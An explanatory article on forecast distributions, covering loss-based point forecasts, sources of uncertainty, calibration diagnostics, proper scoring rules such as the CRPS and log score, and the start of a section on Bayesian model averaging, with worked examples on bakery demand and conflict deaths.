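# Forecast distributions under high uncertainty: Bayesian model averaging, quantile regression forests and simulation ensembles

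## What is a forecast distribution, and why is a single number not enough?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every possible value of an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, next month's sales or the number of people who will die in a war next year. Forecasters call the full set of probabilities the predictive distribution. A point forecast is a single number, which isn't enough for hospitals planning how many beds to keep free, grid operators balancing supply and demand, or agencies that warn of floods. They also need to know how far the outcome could fall from the expected value. Bayesian model averaging produces a predictive distribution by mixing the forecasts of several models, a quantile regression forest by reweighting past outcomes, and a simulation ensemble by running one model many times.

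*Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats point forecasts, prediction intervals and quantiles as summaries of the predictive distribution. A forecaster can calculate these summaries from the distribution but can't recover the distribution from a summary, because very different distributions can share the same one.

### The basic terms

The textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* gives the example of a shop whose point forecast for an item is 500 units and whose past forecast errors have a standard deviation of 20. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the predictive distribution is a bell curve centred on 500.

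The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives, for each value, the probability that the outcome is at or below it. In the shop's forecast, the CDF is 0.31 at 490 units and 0.69 at 510 units, so the probability that demand falls between those values is about 38%.

A quantile is the value that the outcome has a given probability of falling at or below. The 0.975 quantile of the shop's forecast is 539.2 units, so demand has a 97.5% chance of being at or below that number. The 0.5 quantile is the median, here 500 units.

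A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end of the shop's distribution leaves a 95% prediction interval from 460.8 to 539.2.

Climatology is the distribution of past outcomes, used unchanged as the forecast. The term comes from meteorology, but the method works for any quantity with a record. Suppose a country had no deaths from armed conflict in nine of the past twelve months, and 3, 10 and 40 deaths in the other three. The climatological forecast for next month is a 75% chance of 0 deaths and a one-in-twelve chance each of 3, 10 and 40. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of forecast as a benchmark in a contest to forecast conflict deaths. Forecasters often use climatology as a baseline because it needs no model, but it assigns zero probability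 to any outcome missing from the record, such as 41 or 400 deaths.

### Equal averages, opposite risks

Hegre and colleagues illustrate the weakness of a single number with two forecasts of conflict deaths that have the same mean, 1.2. Country A has a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, while country B has a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. (Their article prints "one" for country B, but the means are equal only if the number is two.)

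| Summary of the forecast | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Median | 0 | 2 |
| 0.975 quantile | 0 | 2 |
| 0.995 quantile | 120 | 2 |
| Chance of any deaths | 1% | 60% |
| Chance of 100 deaths or more | 1% | 0% |

An aid agency that received only the mean would treat the two countries alike. The median is worse, since it makes country A look safer. Even a 95% prediction interval misses the risk of 120 deaths in country A, because the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles are both 0. Only the far tail of the distribution distinguishes a country with frequent minor violence from one with a small chance of a massacre.

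Real conflict data look much like country A's. In the records that Hegre and colleagues use, 87% of country-months and 99% of monthly records for small grid cells have no deaths. Severe tension can take a long time to turn into open violence, so point forecasts cluster around zero in the places where an early warning would be most useful.

### How the cost of error picks the number

Many decisions still require a single number. A baker must decide how much to bake, and a relief agency must decide how many trucks to load. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that the best number is the one with the lowest expected loss under the predictive distribution, so it depends on how the loss grows with the size of the error.

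If the loss grows with the square of the error, the best single-number forecast is the mean. The expected squared error equals the variance of the distribution plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, and the forecaster controls only that distance.

If the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, the best number is the median. Raising the forecast slightly increases the error if the outcome is below it and reduces the error by the same amount if the outcome is above it, so the expected error is lowest where the two cases are equally likely. For country A, the expected absolute error is 1.2 deaths for a forecast of 0 (the median) and about 2.4 for a forecast of 1.2 (the mean).

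Gneiting shows what can go wrong when a single-number forecast isn't matched to the error measure used to score it. He simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the true distribution for each day and forecast its mean, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error the pessimist came out slightly ahead of the statistician, at 0.96 against 0.97, and on absolute percentage error the pessimist won by a factor of about 18. The statistician lost on absolute error only by reporting the mean, and reporting the median instead brought that error down to 0.86. The simulation is artificial, but between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error in the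 three most recent of the four business surveys that Gneiting collects.

Overshooting and undershooting often cost different amounts, and then the best number is a quantile that depends on the two costs. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) derives this from the cost function, and the result is the standard solution to the newsvendor problem in operations research. Let h be the cost of each unit left over, p the cost of each unit of unmet demand, and F the CDF of demand. If a seller with Q units in stock adds one more, the extra unit is left over with probability F(Q), which costs h, and sells with probability 1 − F(Q), which saves p. Adding stock is worthwhile until F(Q) reaches p/(p + h), so the best stock is the p/(p + h) quantile of demand. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) covers goods that come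 in whole units, where the best stock is the smallest whole number at which the CDF reaches that level.

*Choice under uncertainty* illustrates this with a bakery. A bagel costs 10 cents to make and sells for $1.50, and the baker gives away any left at the end of the day. Each leftover bagel costs the baker $0.10, and each missed sale costs $1.40 in lost profit. The forecast for the day's demand is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80. The expected cost is lowest if the baker makes enough bagels to meet demand with a probability of 1.40/(1.40 + 0.10), or about 93%. The 0.93 quantile of the forecast is about 618 bagels. Baking 618 has an expected cost of about $16 a day in waste and lost profit, compared with about $48 for baking the mean of 500. If the costs were reversed ($1.40 for each leftover and $0.10 for each missed sale), the best number to bake under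 the same forecast would be only about 380.

Other decisions are yes or no. For these, *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the cost-loss rule, which is to take protective action when the probability of the harmful event is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose that moving medical supplies close to a border costs $50,000, and that being without them in an attack with 100 or more deaths would cost $10 million. The ratio is 0.5%. Country A has a 1% chance of such an attack, so the supplies should move. Country B has no chance of one, so they should stay. The 0.995 quantile leads to the same decisions, since it is above 100 deaths for country A (120) and below 100 for country B (2). The rule is sound only if the forecast is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events occur.

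### Where the uncertainty comes from

Forecasters very often make their distributions too narrow. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), the statistician Rob Hyndman reports testing a common family of time-series models on data held back from fitting. The models' 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of outcomes, depending on the case. Intervals are not always too narrow, and *Choice under uncertainty* notes that those in the M5 competition, a contest in forecasting retail sales, contained the intended share of outcomes. Hyndman attributes the narrowness in his tests to the intervals leaving out some sources of uncertainty. Five sources matter in most problems, and more data affects them very differently.

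**Random shocks** are chance events during the forecast period, such as a coach party stopping at the bakery. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte et al., 2026) classes them as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance itself and which no amount of data removes. More data does improve the estimate of how large the shocks usually are.

**Starting conditions** matter because a forecast of the weather or the economy begins from an imperfect measurement of the present. The resulting uncertainty is mostly epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and better measurement can reduce it, though it is unclear by how much. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports a search for better starting states using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. The search produced skilful forecasts of past dates out to at least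 33 days, more than twice the usual limit. The same starting states helped less in a different model, Pangu-Weather, so part of the gain probably came from offsetting GraphCast's own errors. The result shows that such starting states exist, but not how to find them before the weather has happened. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) traces the long history of the difficulty of separating errors in the starting state from errors in the model.

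**Estimated parameters** are the clearest case of uncertainty that shrinks with more data. Suppose the baker estimates mean demand from 25 independent days of sales. With a daily standard deviation of 80, the estimate has a standard error of 16, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 31 bagels either side. After 2,500 days it is about 3 either side. The 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's sales narrows only from about 160 either side to about 157, because nearly all of its width comes from random shocks. People often confuse the two kinds of interval, and reading a confidence interval as a forecast makes the future look far more certain than it is. Parameter errors matter more in systems that evolve step by step. As Sale and colleagues point out, the same wrong value acts at every step, so the bias can compound.

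**The choice of model** is harder to deal with. Data can help a forecaster choose among existing models, but it cannot supply a model that nobody has thought of. More research does not always narrow the range of forecasts either. In *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) found that projections of future warming varied more across the newer of two successive generations of climate models than across the older one.

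The last source of uncertainty is **future decisions by people**. Climate scientists handle future greenhouse gas emissions with what-if scenarios, to which they assign no probabilities. The average across scenarios is therefore no more likely than any one of them, and Lehner and colleagues call this uncertainty irreducible from the point of view of climate science. A similar problem arises in economics, where *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, lists changes in the economic system during the forecast period as a separate source of error. A forecaster can give a distribution for each scenario, but merging them into one requires judging how likely each scenario is.

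The relative importance of these sources changes as the forecast looks further ahead. Sale and colleagues expect starting conditions to dominate at short range, accumulated shocks to matter more at middle range, and parameters and model structure to dominate at long range. Lehner and colleagues found a similar sequence for global temperature, where natural variability matters most at first, differences between models dominate for much of the first half of the century, and emissions scenarios matter most by about mid-century. A method that captures only shocks and starting conditions may therefore give a good distribution for next week but one that is much too narrow for 2050.

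### Three ways to build a distribution

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) mixes the predictive distributions of several models, weighting each model by its probability given the data. If one model puts demand between 400 and 600 and another between 700 and 900, the mixture covers both ranges, so disagreement between the models widens the forecast. The mixture can only reflect the models the forecaster included.

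A quantile regression forest (QRF) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. It measures resemblance with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into small groups, called leaves, by a series of questions about features such as the day of the week or the temperature. A new case ends up in one leaf of every tree, and past cases that often share a leaf with it receive more weight. The predictive distribution consists of the past outcomes with these weights. For a rainy Monday, the bakery's forecast would rely mostly on earlier rainy Mondays, whereas climatology would weight every past day equally.

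In a simulation ensemble, the forecaster runs a model many times with different starting states, parameters or random shocks, and treats the results as a sample from the predictive distribution. If 30 of 1,000 runs end in a flood, the forecast probability of a flood is 3%. Sale and colleagues demonstrate the idea with 1,000 simulated pendulums that start from slightly different positions and speeds. When all the pendulums start well within the range where they swing back, the runs converge and the uncertainty shrinks. When the starting states straddle the boundary between swinging back and going over the top, the runs split into two groups, and a single average would describe neither. Because every run uses the same equations, the spread between runs does not reflect errors in those equations.

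## How can one tell whether a forecast distribution is well calibrated?

The error of a point forecast is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, but a forecast distribution is harder to check because the outcome is still only one number. If a forecaster gives a flood a 3% chance and the flood happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or an unlikely event may have happened by chance. Calibration can be judged only over a long record, in which events given a 3% chance should happen about 3% of the time.

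Forecasts can be well calibrated but still uninformative. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) therefore proposes that forecasters maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is and, unlike calibration, depends on the forecast alone. Calibration comes first because anyone can produce a sharp forecast by being overconfident.

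In an idealised picture, each outcome is a random draw from a true distribution for that occasion, and an ideal forecaster would state exactly that distribution. Nobody sees the true distribution, even afterwards, so every practical check has to compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

### Coverage, PIT histograms and rank histograms

The simplest check is coverage, the share of a forecaster's 90% prediction intervals that contained the outcome. Counting the misses on each side separately also helps. If 10% of outcomes land above the intervals and none below, the coverage is correct but the intervals sit too low. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, define calibration to require 5% of outcomes on each side of a 90% interval.

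The probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome, extends the check from one interval to the whole distribution. The baker's normal forecast from the earlier example had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, so selling 580 bagels gives a PIT value of 0.84 and selling 420 gives 0.16. Under a calibrated forecast, 10% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile, another 10% fall between the 0.1 and 0.2 quantiles, and so on. A histogram of many PIT values should therefore be flat. With 20 bars, the middle 18 hold the outcomes that fell inside the 90% intervals, so the histogram also shows the intervals' coverage.

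The shape of an uneven histogram gives a clue to the fault:

- A U shape means that too many outcomes landed in the tails, which usually happens because the distributions are too narrow (underdispersed).
- A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide (overdispersed).
- A slope means bias. If the baker's forecasts are always too low, sales land high in each distribution and the bars rise to the right.

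A U-shaped histogram can also arise when forecast distributions have the right width but the wrong centre. Allen and colleagues simulate a forecaster whose distributions are exactly as wide as the ideal forecaster's but centred one unit too high or too low, at random. The 90% intervals contain only 73% of outcomes. The histogram would be U-shaped, and widening the intervals would not correct the centres.

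Counts need an extra step because their CDFs rise in jumps. Country A in the earlier example had a 99% chance of no deaths, so its CDF jumps to 0.99 at zero and the PIT value could never be lower than that. The usual solution, as Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) explain in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, is to draw a random value within the jump. If country A had no deaths, its PIT value would be drawn at random between 0 and 0.99.

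Meteorologists check the calibration of an ensemble with a rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome falls in each place among the sorted members. With M members, there are M + 1 possible places: below all the members, between two neighbours, or above them all. If the members and the outcome are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the outcome is equally likely to fall in each place. Two of the places lie outside the range of the members, so the range should contain the outcome in (M − 1)/(M + 1) of cases, which is 82% for ten members and 96% for 50.

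Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, give this fraction as the usual benchmark for the coverage of a raw ensemble. The outcome falls outside the range of even a perfect ten-member ensemble in 18% of cases, so the absence of a flood in all ten runs doesn't mean a flood is impossible.

### Why a flat histogram is not enough

Gneiting and colleagues demonstrate the limits of these checks with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One can think of μ as everything that anyone could know about today's weather. Four forecasters compete:

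- The ideal forecaster knows μ and states the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is how the outcomes vary over the long run.
- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but mixes the true distribution equally with a copy that is one unit too high or too low, at random.
- "Hamill's forecaster" passes the job at random to one of three students. One forecasts half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one states a standard deviation of 1.3 where the truth is 1.

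| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Mean CRPS | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |

The ideal forecaster, climatology, the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster all have nearly perfect coverage and essentially flat PIT histograms. Climatology passes these checks because its probabilities match the long-run frequencies, although it makes the same forecast every day. The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster pass because errors in opposite directions cancel out over many rounds. The four forecasters' distributions differ in width, and the ideal forecaster's are the sharpest.

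The rule of choosing the sharpest forecaster with a flat histogram works in this simulation, but it can fail. Suppose wild and quiet days are equally common, and outcomes have a standard deviation of 4 on wild days and 1 on quiet days. A forecaster built with a method from Gneiting and colleagues' paper issues an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with standard deviations of 4 and 2 on wild days and 2 and 1 on quiet days. These forecasts are too narrow on wild days and too wide on quiet ones, and the two errors cancel exactly, so the PIT histogram is flat. Their average variance is 6.25, against 8.5 for the true distributions. Following the rule would therefore mean choosing this forecaster over the ideal one.

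*On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) reports that natural examples where the sharpness principle holds are hard to find if calibration means only a flat PIT histogram. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that some statisticians doubt that evaluation needs sharpness as a separate criterion. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) shows that the sharpness principle holds under a stricter form of calibration called auto-calibration, where the sharpest forecaster also has the best expected score.

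### Calibration given the forecast

A forecast is auto-calibrated if, across all the occasions when the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The baker would collect all the days with a forecast of mean 500 and standard deviation 80, and check whether sales on those days had that mean and spread. The forecaster in the wild-and-quiet example fails this test because outcomes on wild days vary more than forecast, but climatology passes it, so sharpness still matters.

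Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, show that auto-calibration implies a flat PIT histogram but not the reverse. Auto-calibration is hard to check because most forecasters never issue exactly the same distribution twice, so each forecast has only one outcome to compare it with. Resin and colleagues describe checking it as very difficult, if not impossible, for outcomes on a continuous scale. It is easier for yes-or-no events, where the forecast is a single probability that can be issued on many occasions.

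A workable compromise is to check one feature of the distribution at a time. For threshold calibration, the baker picks a threshold, such as 550 bagels, and looks at the days when the forecast gave a 70% chance of selling no more than that. Sales should have been at or below 550 on 70% of those days. For quantile calibration, the baker looks at the days when the 0.9 quantile was about 600. Sales should have been at or below 600 on 90% of them. A reliability diagram plots the stated values against the observed ones, and a calibrated forecast lies close to the diagonal.

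Older reliability diagrams sort the forecasts into bins, and their shape can change with the choice of bins. Gneiting and Resin instead use isotonic regression, which assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. For example, if the stated chances of an event on four days were 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, and the event happened on the second and fourth days, the observed frequencies are 0, 1, 0 and 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method replaces each with their average, giving 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which never decreases. With hundreds of days, the same procedure draws the curve without anyone having to choose bins. Gneiting and Resin also add a band that shows how far the curve could stray by chance if the forecast were calibrated.

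They apply this to the Bank of England's quarterly forecasts of consumer price index (CPI) inflation, which date back to 2004 and are full distributions. One quarter ahead, the forecasts depart only slightly from the diagonal at the 2% inflation target and at the 0.75 quantile. Four or more quarters ahead, the departures are much larger. These longer-range forecasts also score worse than a fixed forecast based on the outcomes of the whole period, which forecasters could not have known at the time.

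No single diagram can establish that a forecast is well calibrated. Resin and colleagues construct a forecast that passes the PIT, threshold and quantile checks but isn't auto-calibrated, and they recommend combining several checks. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) points out that good overall calibration doesn't guarantee good calibration for extreme outcomes alone.

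### Proper scoring rules

Calibration checks can show that a forecast is faulty, but they don't directly rank two competing forecasts. To rank them, forecasters use a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty based on the forecast distribution and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting the distribution they actually believe.

Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 60%, and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). An honest forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.40, so the forecaster can lower the expected penalty by exaggerating. If the gap is squared, the expected penalty is 0.24 for the honest forecast and still 0.40 for the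 forecast of 100%, and 60% has the lowest expected penalty of any forecast. This squared penalty is called the Brier score.

Three proper scores are common for numerical outcomes.

**The log score** is minus the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome y:

log score = −log f(y)

It depends only on what the forecast said about the value that occurred. Probability placed close to the outcome earns no credit.

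**The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** compares the forecast CDF, F, with a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below z and 0 otherwise. At each threshold z, the squared gap is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome is at or below z, and the integral adds up these scores over all thresholds. The same number has a second formula:

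CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and E denotes the average. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second term is subtracted, and it lowers the score more when the forecast is more spread out. Without it, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median. For a single-number forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, such as bagels or deaths.

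**The interval score** judges only a prediction interval from l to u, with a stated coverage of 1 − α:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

The shop from the first example had a 95% interval from 460.8 to 539.2 units, which is 78.4 wide. If demand turns out to be 500, the score is 78.4. If demand is 545, which is 5.8 units above the interval, the penalty is 40 × 5.8 = 232 and the score is 310.4. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 2/α (here 40) whenever the outcome lies above the interval. The two effects balance when the chance of that is α/2, so a forecaster expects the best score by putting the upper end at the quantile they believe is correct.

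### Two forecasts and four verdicts

Proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Hegre and colleagues give an example with two forecasts of conflict deaths. Forecast A gives a 90% chance to 0 deaths and a 10% chance to 101. Forecast B gives a 50% chance to 0 and a 50% chance to 120. Each forecast applies to two cases, one with 0 deaths and the other with 101.

If the outcome is 0, the step function is 1 between 0 and 101, while forecast A's CDF is 0.9. The squared gap is 0.01 over a length of 101, so the CRPS is 1.01. If the outcome is 101, the step function is 0 over the same stretch, so the CRPS is 0.81 × 101 = 81.81. Forecast B's CDF is 0.5 from 0 to 120, so the squared gap is 0.25 and the CRPS is 0.25 × 120 = 30 for either outcome.

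The second formula gives the same results. For forecast A and the outcome of 101, the average distance to the outcome is 0.9 × 101 = 90.9. Two draws from A have an 18% chance of differing, always by 101, so half their average distance is 9.09. Subtracting this from 90.9 gives 81.81.

The log score (with natural logarithms) and the score for 90% intervals give different rankings when applied to the same cases. The table also includes the binned log score that Hegre and colleagues use.

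| Score | A, outcome 0 | A, outcome 101 | A, average | B, outcome 0 | B, outcome 101 | B, average | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.01 | 81.81 | 41.41 | 30 | 30 | 30 | B |
| Log score | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.69 | infinite | infinite | A |
| Binned log score | 0.12 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | B |
| Score for 90% interval | 101 | 101 | 101 | 120 | 120 | 120 | A |

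B does better on the CRPS because half its probability was near the outcome of 101 deaths, while 90% of A's was 101 deaths away. The log score does not account for distance, so B's penalty is infinite because it gave no probability to exactly 101 deaths, even though 120 was close. A does better on the interval score because both forecasts' intervals contain both outcomes and A's is narrower.

The CRPS ranking also depends on the mix of cases. Deaths occur in half of the cases in this example, but A gave them only a 10% chance. If outcomes of 101 made up fewer than about 36% of the cases, A would have the lower average CRPS. In real conflict data, where 87% of country-months have no deaths, a forecast like A would usually score better than one like B.

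Infinite log scores occur in practice too. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) compares solar flare forecasts, one of which, ASSA, has an infinite mean log score. The mean becomes infinite if even one outcome occurs that had a forecast probability of zero, however good the other forecasts are. The same happens to a climatological forecast if an outcome missing from the record occurs.

Hegre and colleagues avoid infinite scores by sorting death counts into 11 bins, such as 51 to 100 and 101 to 250, and adding one imaginary sample to each bin. Because 101 and 120 fall in the same bin, B now beats A. The ranking therefore depends on the bin boundaries, and the adjusted score is no longer proper for the exact number of deaths.

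Even when no outcome has zero probability, the log score is much more sensitive than the CRPS to surprises. For a normal forecast with a standard deviation of 1, an outcome five standard deviations from the centre has a log score of about 13.4 and a CRPS of about 4.4. At ten standard deviations, the log score is about 50.9 and the CRPS about 9.4. Gneiting and colleagues prefer the CRPS because it is more robust to such outcomes. The log score's heavier penalty is also reasonable, because a forecaster who treated a real event as practically impossible has made a serious error, and the CRPS penalises it only in proportion to the distance. Hegre and colleagues rank the entries in their contest by the CRPS but also report the binned log score and the interval score.

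### Large cases and small ensembles

Because the CRPS has the units of the outcome, cases with large outcomes dominate its average. Suppose one forecaster has a CRPS of 500 deaths for a country at war and 0.10 for each of 99 peaceful countries. A rival has 490 for the country at war and 0.15 for each of the others. The rival has the better average, about 5.05 against 5.10, even though its score is 50% worse in 99 of the 100 countries.

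One solution is to take the logarithm of outcomes and forecasts before computing the score, which reduces the influence of the largest wars. The earlier VIEWS contest scored logged deaths, while the 2023/24 contest returned to raw counts. The choice depends on whether an error of 1,000 deaths in a major war matters more to the user than one of 10 deaths in a quiet country. For forecasts that give a probability density, the log score largely avoids the problem, because a change of units adds the same constant to every forecaster's score.

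Small ensembles distort the CRPS in a different way, because the usual score treats the M members as the whole distribution, each with probability 1/M. The spread credit is then half the average distance over all M² pairs of members. These include M pairs of a member with itself, whose distance is zero, so the credit is only 1 − 1/M times what it should be. If the members are draws from the true distribution, the expected CRPS is 1 + 1/M times that of the true distribution itself. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, a five-member ensemble drawn from the ideal forecast would have an expected score of about 0.68, which is worse than the 0.63 of the unfocused forecaster, whose distribution is wrong but is scored in full.

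The ordinary formula can also reward overconfidence. For normal distributions, a five-member ensemble gets its best expected score when its standard deviation is about 31% too small. With 50 members, the best standard deviation is only about 4% too small.

The "fair" CRPS removes the bias by averaging over only the M(M − 1) pairs of different members:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

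The expected value of the fair CRPS equals the CRPS of the distribution that the ensemble members came from, whatever the size of the ensemble. The fair version is right for judging a model that could be run more times, but the ordinary CRPS is right if the user will act on only the members already run.

The difference affects the conflict contest, which uses the ordinary formula. Entrants submit 1,000 samples, so their scores are only about 0.1% too high. A climatological benchmark that uses the past 12 months has 12 members, so its score would be about 8% too high if those months were draws from the true distribution.

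### Splitting a score into its parts

A score alone doesn't show why one forecast beat another, because a systematic bias and a lack of information can produce the same average score. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes this as a known limitation of ranking forecasts by scores. A forecaster can correct a bias with past data, but a lack of information requires a better model. Besher and colleagues found in their tests that the best model can depend on whether one compares calibration, sharpness or accuracy.

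Statisticians deal with this by splitting the average score into three parts:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The calculation uses the mean scores of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts, and one fixed distribution made up of all the outcomes in the sample. Recalibration replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes that typically follow such a forecast. Miscalibration is the mean score of the original forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones, and it measures what the forecaster lost by stating the wrong probabilities. Discrimination is the mean score of the fixed distribution minus that of the recalibrated forecasts, and it measures what the forecaster gained by telling one occasion from another. Uncertainty is the mean score of the fixed distribution, which depends only on the outcomes.

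In the simulation, climatology has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its CRPS of 0.78 consists entirely of uncertainty. The ideal forecaster has the same uncertainty, but discrimination lowers its CRPS by about 0.22, to 0.56. A skill score can be calculated as discrimination minus miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. It is zero for climatology and negative for worse forecasts. By this measure, the Bank of England's inflation forecasts have no skill four or more quarters ahead.

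Recalibration is the difficult step. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) reviews the earlier methods for the CRPS. One pools the outcomes of identical forecasts. If every forecast is different, this method replaces each forecast with its own outcome, which has a score of zero, so the entire original score counts as miscalibration. Another popular method can produce negative parts, which have no sensible meaning. The paper instead uses a version of isotonic regression for whole distributions, which never produces negative parts but again assumes that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes.

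That assumption can hide information. Allen and colleagues apply the same approach to the interval score and include a forecaster who always gets the sign of μ wrong. Reversing the sign would make these forecasts ideal, yet the method gives them zero discrimination. Such forecasts are unlikely in practice. Having too few cases is a more common limitation, and Allen and colleagues recommend at least 500.

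They also tested eight methods that produce 90% intervals on real data. In a dataset on school pupils' achievement, all eight had roughly the right coverage, but for most of them miscalibration was larger than discrimination, so their interval scores were worse than that of a single fixed interval for every pupil. The exact sizes of these two components are uncertain because the dataset had 433 test cases, fewer than they recommend. The methods were more useful on two larger datasets, on bicycle hire and on comments on Facebook posts, where coverage was again about right for all eight.

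## How does Bayesian model averaging build a distribution from several models?

Forecasters who have several models often pick the one that best fits past data and treat it as certain to be right. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) warn in *Bayesian model averaging*, the standard tutorial on the subject, that this makes forecasts overconfident because it ignores the uncertainty about which model to use. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) avoids this by keeping every candidate model in the forecast.

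### The mixture formula

Hinne, Gronau and colleagues (2020), in *A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging*, illustrate the method with the example of a late train. A passenger thinks there is a 60% chance that the train is stuck behind a freight train, a 25% chance that a hailstorm has delayed it and a 15% chance of a serious accident. Each explanation is a model with its own distribution of delays. Suppose the chance of the train arriving within ten minutes is 90% if it is behind a freight train, 20% after a hailstorm and zero after an accident. Using only the most likely explanation gives a 90% chance of arrival within ten minutes. Averaging all three, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0, or 59%.

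This average is an application of the law of total probability. If exactly one of several cases holds, the probability of an event is the sum of its probabilities in each case, multiplied by the probability of that case. For a set of models M₁, M₂ and so on, the BMA predictive distribution of a quantity y is therefore

p(y | data) = Σₖ p(y | Mₖ, data) × p(Mₖ | data)

The weights come from Bayes' rule:

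p(Mₖ | data) = p(data | Mₖ) p(Mₖ) / Σⱼ p(data | Mⱼ) p(Mⱼ)

Here p(Mₖ) is the prior model probability, the model's weight before the forecaster has seen any data. The marginal likelihood, p(data | Mₖ), is the probability the model assigned to the data before they were observed.

Suppose ten minutes pass and no train comes. The probability of this was 10% under the freight explanation, 80% under the hailstorm and 100% under the accident. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.06, 0.20 and 0.15, and dividing each product by their sum gives new weights of about 15%, 49% and 37%. The freight explanation, which the passenger would have picked at the start, is now the least likely.

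### Why needless flexibility lowers a model's weight

Most models have parameters to estimate, such as the effect of rain on sales. Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, write the marginal likelihood as an average over all the values that the parameters θ could take, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand:

p(data | Mₖ) = ∫ p(data | θ, Mₖ) p(θ | Mₖ) dθ

A flexible model can fit almost any data with the right parameter values, but the average over its parameter values also includes those that fit badly. Suppose the baker from the earlier sections wants to know whether rain changes the chance of selling more than the usual median number of bagels. In model A, rain makes no difference, so the chance is 50%. In model B, the chance can be anything from 0% to 100%, with all values equally likely beforehand. Sales exceeded the median on six of ten rainy days.

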